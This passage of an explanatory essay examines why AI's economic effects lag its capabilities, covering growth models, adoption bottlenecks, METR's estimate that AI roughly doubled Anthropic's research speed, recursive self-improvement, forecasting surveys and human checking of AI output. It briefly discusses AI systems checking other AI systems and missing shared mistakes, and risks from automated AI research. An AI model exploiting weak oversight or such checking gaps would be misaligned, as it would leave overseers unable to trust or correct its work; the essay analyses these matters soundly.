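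That list doesn't include σ. Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks, and find that they do not prevent an explosion in growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti could accept this, because growth explodes in their faster simulation too. The two groups disagree mainly about speed. Halving the number of tasks that people do takes about 40 years at the historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year, and about 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent. For growth to explode within six years, either automation would have to be much faster than 4 per cent a year, or the remaining human tasks would have to hold back the economy far less than Jones and Tonetti think.

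The six years are doubtful for another reason. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In practice, researchers have to divide a problem into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. If a project divides into only 1,000 useful parts, another million AI researchers will add very little. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but it also thinks that the usual evidence for one assumes too much about how well research divides.

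## Whether advanced AI could remove the bottlenecks itself

People removed the bottlenecks in the historical cases. Engineers redesigned factories around the electric motor, port employers and unions negotiated over shipping containers, and a central bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa did not legally count as banking. Much of this was planning, calculating and writing, which language models increasingly do. Unlike the electric motor, a capable enough AI system might design the power plants, products and procedures that its own use depends on.

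Narayanan and Kapoor expect advanced AI to help only a little in removing the bottlenecks, whereas Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects it to help a great deal. All three accept that bottlenecks limit AI's effects today.

### Limits outside the technology

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has its effects when people use it, not when a company develops it. Making it useful takes practice in real conditions, and the consequences of mistakes limit how fast anyone can get that practice. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because developers had to move them into harder conditions gradually to avoid endangering people.

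Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, may have to do this learning separately. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, and societies limit how quickly that can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that their argument would hold even if AI research became arbitrarily fast. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they argue that an AI system can't overcome outside limits by improving its own design. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI takes on, so the parts that are still slow tend to be slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

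As evidence, they cite about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation. This is good evidence that people hold back from using more capable software when mistakes are serious. The self-driving car is a weaker example, because the software was not good enough for much of those two decades. Human learners need less practice than that software did, and a more capable system might have too.

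Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The concession is important because self-improvement would make little difference if outside limits were all that mattered. They also restrict the argument to economic effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

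### AI as engineer, manager and lawyer

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI just like earlier technologies. One possible difference is that AI could itself do some of the work that people had to do before earlier technologies could have their full effect. The table applies this idea to four of the bottlenecks from earlier cases.

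| Bottleneck | Work AI could take over | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A drug's final trial | Finding patients, analysing results, writing the application | Treating each patient for a year |
| Too few gas turbines | Designing a new factory, scheduling its suppliers | Building it, and betting that demand will last |
| Rules on who may read scans | Gathering evidence, drafting a new rule | A decision by regulators or legislators |
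| Office work organised around people | Connecting systems, recording what staff know | Managers' decision to change, and staff's willingness to help |

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals don't grow faster when the scientist studying them is more intelligent. Second, data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and fears. Fifth, nothing can break the laws of physics.

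Amodei's list of limits is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but he thinks that most of them are severe only at first and that AI will gradually find ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

The plan for rentosertib allows four years from the start of its final trial to approval. If AI halved the 26 months of recruitment and cut the ten months of analysis and review to one, the whole process would still take 26 months, only 1.8 times faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so a drug with a large effect could get through much faster. AI could also put more good drugs in trials at once. Progress might then be ten times faster even if each drug still took two years, provided there were enough hospitals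 and patients.

The argument also assumes that AI can already do the work of an engineer or manager, or soon will. That is only partly true so far. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate their work. The test was small and covered only one employer, and a failure is weak evidence about what models will be able to do a year later. By contrast, in Claude's translation of Bun, AI did most of the work of replacing an old system, the kind of job that has often held up a new technology.

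### Factories that build factories

A rapid expansion would need physical work, such as building turbines and hospitals, as well as plans. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen. AI would first direct human workers, so that a novice could do jobs that now take years of training. Robots would later replace the workers, and robot-run factories would build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year with existing physical technology.

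If a population of ten million robots doubled every year, it would reach a billion in less than seven years. But it could grow only as fast as the slowest-growing input it needed. The engine maker INNIO's expansion plan, for example, amounts to a doubling every 3.3 years. If supplies of power equipment grew at that pace and limited the robots to the same rate, reaching a billion would take about 22 years.

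However, INNIO's plan reflects the need to hire and train people and a worry about building too much, rather than a physical limit. AI could ease the staffing problem. The first stage of Forethought's scenario is the more plausible one for the next few years. Data centre builders are short of electricians, and a novice with good instructions might do some of their work if licensing rules allowed it.

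Permission seems harder for AI to supply. Voters who reject a data centre because of its noise won't change their minds just because a robot can build it in half the time. Companies could offer them more money or a quieter design, and AI could help with both. Companies could also move to places that want the factories, which may be the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. An industrial expansion needs permission from only some governments, just as London's dockers could delay containers at Tilbury but could not stop Rotterdam from handling them.

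### Mathematics and biology as tests

Mathematics needs very little from the outside world. Proving a theorem doesn't require building a factory or recruiting patients, and mathematicians can rely on a proof as soon as someone has checked it. If outside limits cause most delays, AI should change mathematics almost as soon as it is capable enough.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

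A proof can be far easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes only seconds. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with code that can be checked by Lean, a program that checks every logical step, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People would have to read the other 400 or so, but 100 specialists could finish in a month if each paper took one specialist a week.

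Three weeks before OpenAI's release, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggested that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress stayed slow in messier fields. The reason is that AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Most of the new theorems also won't change output or health until somebody finds a use for them outside mathematics, which may require all the usual complements.

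Biology depends more on physical experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. That is nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But in early October nobody yet knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). To find out, somebody has to make the enzymes in a laboratory and watch what they do.

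A few weeks without an answer is not a long delay. It is also unclear how much of the discovery was Claude's. CNN quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Even so, AI shortened the search to less than a day, and laboratory work then became the slow stage.

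### What could hold back AI research

AI research faces more outside constraints than mathematics but fewer than biology. It needs no patients and few permits, but it needs a lot of computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better models. A shortage of labour, computing power or data could weaken this loop.

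Human labour still limits research if AI can do only part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues that research may not have sped up nearly as much. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, Amdahl's law implies that even instant coding would only double the number of projects. The engineers must then be using more code per project, and some of it probably adds little. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

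AI could supply the rest of the labour too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that automation would expand the leading laboratories' effective workforces from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. But somebody has to organise so many workers. Epoch AI thinks that in the past a lack of inputs has usually limited research more than the difficulty of using them in parallel, and that this difficulty could matter much more if AI makes researchers plentiful. Companies are working on this with software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

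Researchers need computing power to run AI assistants, to test ideas and to train the final model. If a company can run only ten large experiments a day, a million AI researchers can propose more but can't run them. Some better algorithms help only in very large models, so finding them early is of little use until the company has enough chips and electricity.

Data can run short in a similar way. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Companies can benefit only once from removing poor text, but AI might be able to produce almost unlimited new practice tasks.

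### When would the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop must be to keep accelerating with no extra people or computers. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raised a model's score by about 0.065 points, and efficiency grew about as fast as research effort. Each one-point gain must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive to produce the next point (15 × 0.065 is roughly one).

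Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent a point. At that rate, each point leads to a little more than half a point of further progress, and the acceleration gradually fades. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the newest models could be above the 9 per cent average and closer to the threshold.

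*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing. Both have to grow fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If AI can do nine tasks in ten with very little computing, the research still has to wait for people to do the tenth. If AI can do every task but a company's computers can run only 100 AI researchers, the company gains only 100 researchers.

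Tadepalli ran many simulations with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of them. The amount of research per unit of computing was the weaker condition in 80 per cent. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations where this efficiency grew slowest, compared with 85 per cent of those where it grew fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. If either seriously limits progress, 49 per cent is too high.

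### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the main figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

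| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the true speed is twice the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

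Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. People who have seen the private evidence can also disagree about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

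By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month earlier, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

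These accounts may be compatible. Anthropic's staff may use AI more effectively, or Google may have sped up after it wrote its report. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Kavukcuoglu has an interest in making the progress sound impressive. AI is probably speeding up research in at least one leading company, but the size of the gain is uncertain and may differ a lot between companies.

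Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that no clear bottleneck prevents full self-improvement. That goes too far, because a shortage of experiments or good judgement might become visible only after AI has sped up everything else, just as the slow railways began to matter once ports had cranes.

Even a large speed-up in AI research would not speed up AI's effects by the same factor. Suppose a new model takes two years to develop and firms then need five years to reorganise around it. If research becomes twice as fast, the effects arrive after six years instead of seven. They arrive much sooner only if the new model also shortens the reorganisation, perhaps because it needs less checking or can do more of the work itself.

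### Human checking as the last limit

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human checking will limit growth once machines can do most work cheaply. Computers keep getting cheaper, but people read and think no faster than before, and sometimes they have to wait to see how a decision turns out. If checking a case takes 20 minutes, one person can check 24 in an eight-hour day. That is half of the cases if AI handles 48 a day, but only 0.5 per cent if it handles 4,800.

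Catalini and colleagues point out that AI caught on first where people can judge the result in seconds, as with pictures, chat and short pieces of code. They also expect people who can check AI's work well to become scarcer. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, and if firms give that work to AI, fewer people will become experts.

One weakness of this argument is that people don't have to check everything. If an insurer finds no mistakes in 300 claims chosen at random, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, whether AI has settled 5,000 claims or five million. But sampling works badly for rare disasters. To be equally confident that serious mistakes occur in fewer than one in 100,000 claims, the insurer would have to check about 300,000 claims and find none.

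Computers can also do some of the checking. Lean can check a proof, and automatic tests caught most of the mistakes in Bun's translation. For work with no such test, a firm could use a second AI system to check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence because both may miss the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 500 mistakes. A checker that catches 90 per cent of them leaves 50. But if the checker is a similar model and overlooks half of the mistakes for the same reasons the first model made them, at least 250 get through. Using different models and having people check a sample of what both approve would reduce the problem but not remove it.

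A lack of checkers also doesn't physically stop anyone from using AI. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip the checks when the harm from a mistake would fall on someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good business. Both can be right about different firms, since an insurer that pays false claims loses its own money, while a firm that leaks its customers' data may lose very little. Where firms skip the checks, both AI and the damage it causes spread faster.

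Catalini and colleagues themselves think that society could expand its capacity to check by investing in monitoring and training. Human checking is therefore a limit only while it grows more slowly than the work that needs checking. Someone also has to act on the results. If trials showed that AI could safely clear normal scans alone, American officials could change the payment rules within months or leave them in place for decades, as they left the 1931 railway ruling. More capable AI could help run the trials and write the new rules, but officials would still decide when to change them.

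## Turning forecasts of capability into forecasts of effects

Forecasting when AI will change something requires estimating both when it will be able to do the work and how long people will then take to use it. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong partly because it left out the second estimate. Experts still disagree widely about how long adoption will take, even when they assume the same AI capabilities.

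### Fast AI, ordinary growth

From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey with separate questions about AI's progress and its effects on the US economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

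Participants read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The researchers reminded participants that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

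On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Together, they gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 per cent chance. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid progress.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
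|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth averaged 2.4 per cent from 2021 to 2025, so the economists' overall forecast is for almost no change. Even with rapid progress, they expect growth of 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, far below the nearly 10 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. But at 3.5 per cent a year, an economy doubles in 20 years instead of 28. The economists were very unsure about growth in this scenario, with a typical 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

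In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build.

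Economists expect the use of AI to lag behind its capabilities. Even if AI can surpass people at most tasks by 2030, they expect workers to use generative AI in only 24 per cent of their working hours that year. Another reason for the modest growth forecasts is that fewer people would be working. In the rapid scenario, output per hour would grow by 4 per cent a year, but economists expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with roughly half of that fall due to AI.

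### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and divided their variance, a measure of their spread, into four parts. The table shows each part's share of the variance in forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

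| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What growth will be in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

About five sixths of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own answers. Nearly all the disagreement is about what growth would be in a given scenario, which is the opposite of Cunningham's view.

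Disagreement about AI's progress counts for little here because most of these economists think that even very capable AI would change growth only slightly. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a 6.7 per cent chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Suppose one economist from each end expects growth of 2.4 per cent without rapid progress and 3.3 per cent with it. Their overall forecasts are 2.46 and 2.58 per cent, although one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. If both expected rapid AI progress to bring 30 per cent growth, their overall forecasts would be 4.2 and 7.9 per cent. Cunningham could therefore still be right about people who expect huge effects.

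Participants may also have pictured different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because in their written explanations participants mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, by expecting faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics. In a related survey in February 2026, participants thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

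### Are the forecasts too low?

*FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that many of FRI's forecasts are too cautious by a factor of about ten. The blogger, who took part as a superforecaster, forecast economic growth of 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times larger.

The main argument is that capable AI would change how technology spreads. AI could run new companies with very few human employees, and these could replace existing firms that are slow to reorganise. This has some precedent, since new factories and ports often adopted a technology before old ones did. The new companies would still need power, sites and licences, and an economy 260 times larger would need vastly more power and sites.

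Bayesian Investor also suspects that participants stayed too close to past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, because the survey displayed historical data prominently. The participants may also be unrepresentative, since the survey took about eight hours and only 3 per cent of the experts invited completed it. Bayesian Investor wonders whether the AI company employees who took part were the ones who saw the least effect from AI, but nobody has checked this.

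Diffusion lags explain the forecasts for the 2020s much better than those for the 2040s. Most of 2025–2029 would pass before AI reached the level in the rapid scenario, so growth could hardly respond in time. But by 2045, firms would have had that AI for about 15 years, along with robots able to do much of the physical work of reorganising. A lag would have to be very long to keep growth at 3.5 per cent on its own. The economists may have been thinking of weak links that AI can't remove, or of a burst of growth that is over by then. One of them wrote that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if most industries had finished adopting AI by 2045. The survey didn't ask about growth in the years in between, so we can't tell how many economists expected such a burst.

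*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models much larger effects. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030. But AI is then already *performing* almost half of today's cognitive work, whereas the institute's rapid scenario specifies only that AI *could* do such work. Much of the difference between 15 and 3.3 per cent may therefore come from the adoption that the extreme scenario assumes.

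### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

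The forecasters' main new evidence was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which surprised them. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly earlier dates than before. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the AI-driven speed-up they now infer from METR's report. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought one forecaster's date for automated coding forward by more than a year.

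The group has also overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

Even if the prediction is exactly right and a company has such a system in December 2027, the company may at first use it only for its own research. The date doesn't show when patients will live longer or when insurers will settle claims with fewer staff. Mowshowitz lists the time until AI has a capability and the time until it affects the physical world as separate forecasts.

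Researchers can give very different dates for a capability and for its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates now look late to many forecasters, but the 69-year gap is still striking because changing the wording of such questions usually shifts answers by only 10 to 15 years.

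*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters of AI, not the most cautious, will set the pace at which its capabilities have effects. In the group's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Once the companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The group accepts that robots and factories face more barriers but doesn't think those barriers are insurmountable.

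The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The study is good evidence of fast adoption, but it doesn't show that patients did better.

Aggressive adopters determine how quickly some effects happen, but not others. One AI company can speed up AI research without help from any other firm. But national productivity and average health depend more on the majority, who adopt more slowly. If firms that produce 5 per cent of a country's output double their production and the rest don't change, national output rises by only 5 per cent.

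### A staged forecast for breast screening

Forecasters can get from a capability to an effect by estimating each stage separately. For example, the effect might be that AI halves the hours American radiologists spend reading screening mammograms. Only one radiologist reads each mammogram in the United States, so AI would have to clear about half of them without a radiologist. The numbers in the table are illustrative guesses, counted from the start of 2027.

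| Stage | Years it takes | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Making software accurate enough to work alone | 0–2 | At once |
| Testing it in a large trial | 3–5 | When the software is ready |
| Changing the rules on who may read scans and on payment | 1–8 | After the trial |
| Connecting hospital systems and planning new routines | 2–4 | Alongside the trial |
| Spreading to enough hospitals | 2–5 | When the rules and systems are ready |

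The Swedish trial took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the full results. Faster enrolment could shorten that, but it wouldn't shorten the two-year wait for missed cancers to appear, so three years is about the minimum.

Connecting hospital systems adds nothing to the total, because even at its slowest it takes no longer than the trial and the rule change do at their fastest. The other four stages follow one another and take six to 20 years in total, so the effect would arrive between 2033 and 2047. The midpoint of each stage's range gives a date of 2040.

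The stages are unlikely to all run at their fastest or all at their slowest. If every length within a stage's range is equally likely and the stages don't affect one another, there is an 80 per cent chance that the total is between about ten and 16 years, which means the last stage would end between 2037 and 2043. The range should be wider if delays tend to occur together, as they would if one sceptical official could hold up both the rules and the payments.

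The rule change accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the total, and the software for about 6 per cent. A forecaster who knew exactly when the software would arrive would still know very little about when the effect would occur. Finding out whether officials were willing to change the rules would be much more useful.

If officials worked on new rules during the trial instead of after it, and made them conditional on a good result, the middle estimate would be about three years earlier.

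So far the example assumes that every stage eventually succeeds. If there is a one in four chance that officials never change the rules, the chance of the effect arriving by 2043 falls from about 90 to 68 per cent. A forecast that gives only a range of dates leaves out the chance that the effect never arrives.

### Early signs

Forecasters can check whether bottlenecks are easing long before the effects appear in national statistics.

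| Sign | Recent figure | Change that would suggest effects are nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | About 3% in 2024 | Above 13% before 2030 |
| Wait for a new power plant to join the US grid | Median of 4.8 years in early 2026 | A steady fall |
| Extra cost of buying someone else's place in the turbine queue | 46% in one deal | A smaller premium while orders stay high |
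| Google's code changes that need a person to steer or contribute | About 88% in late 2026 | A fall with no rise in faults |
| Authorised US medical devices that use generative AI | None found by September 2026 | A first approval, then payment for its use |

The first sign is probably the most useful, because economists have already forecast it. They expect the share of work hours in 2030 to be 10 per cent overall, 13 per cent with moderate AI progress and 24 per cent with rapid progress. If the share reaches 20 per cent by 2028, they have underestimated the speed of diffusion.

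Prices are harder to interpret. The premium for a turbine could shrink because factories had caught up with demand or because data centre developers had run out of money. Only the first would bring AI's effects closer, so the volume of orders matters as well as the price.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are signs of capability, so to forecast effects it would make sense to add signs of use, such as hospitals letting AI clear scans without human review or insurers letting it settle most claims.

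### When harms need less than defences

A single average lag between capability and effect would be badly wrong for some purposes, because different effects need different complements. Within weeks, AI can speed up research at the company that built it, while a medicine has to go through trials. Some harms also need fewer complements than the benefits do, or than the defences against those harms do.

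Cryptography is a recent example. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

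Replacing the older methods is slow because so many systems use them. An organisation has to find each one, update or replace it, and check that everything still works. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method, so a bank that has upgraded its own systems may have to keep the old method for customers and partners who haven't. Container ports had the same problem when the ports they traded with had no cranes.

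Faster AI can make the gap worse even if it helps both sides. Suppose attackers need three years to turn a weakness into a working attack, and an organisation needs five years to replace its systems. The organisation is exposed for two years. If AI halves the attackers' time but cuts the organisation's by only a fifth, the attack is ready after a year and a half and the defence after four, so the exposure grows to two and a half years. (These numbers are invented and say nothing about the weaknesses announced in December.)

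The announcement also shows how defenders can gain time. The companies told the US government before they told the public, and they are withholding their methods. They have also moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, so much of the earlier delay must have been due to priorities. Hospitals and small firms will find it harder to move this fast, because they have fewer specialists and often depend on equipment that only the manufacturer can update.

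Some harms would arrive late. Mass unemployment, for example, would require firms to reorganise first, so it would face many of the same delays as the productivity gains. Some defences are also fast. When a flaw is in a single widely used program, its maker can send a fix to millions of devices within days. The slowest step may be finding the flaw, which AI can speed up.
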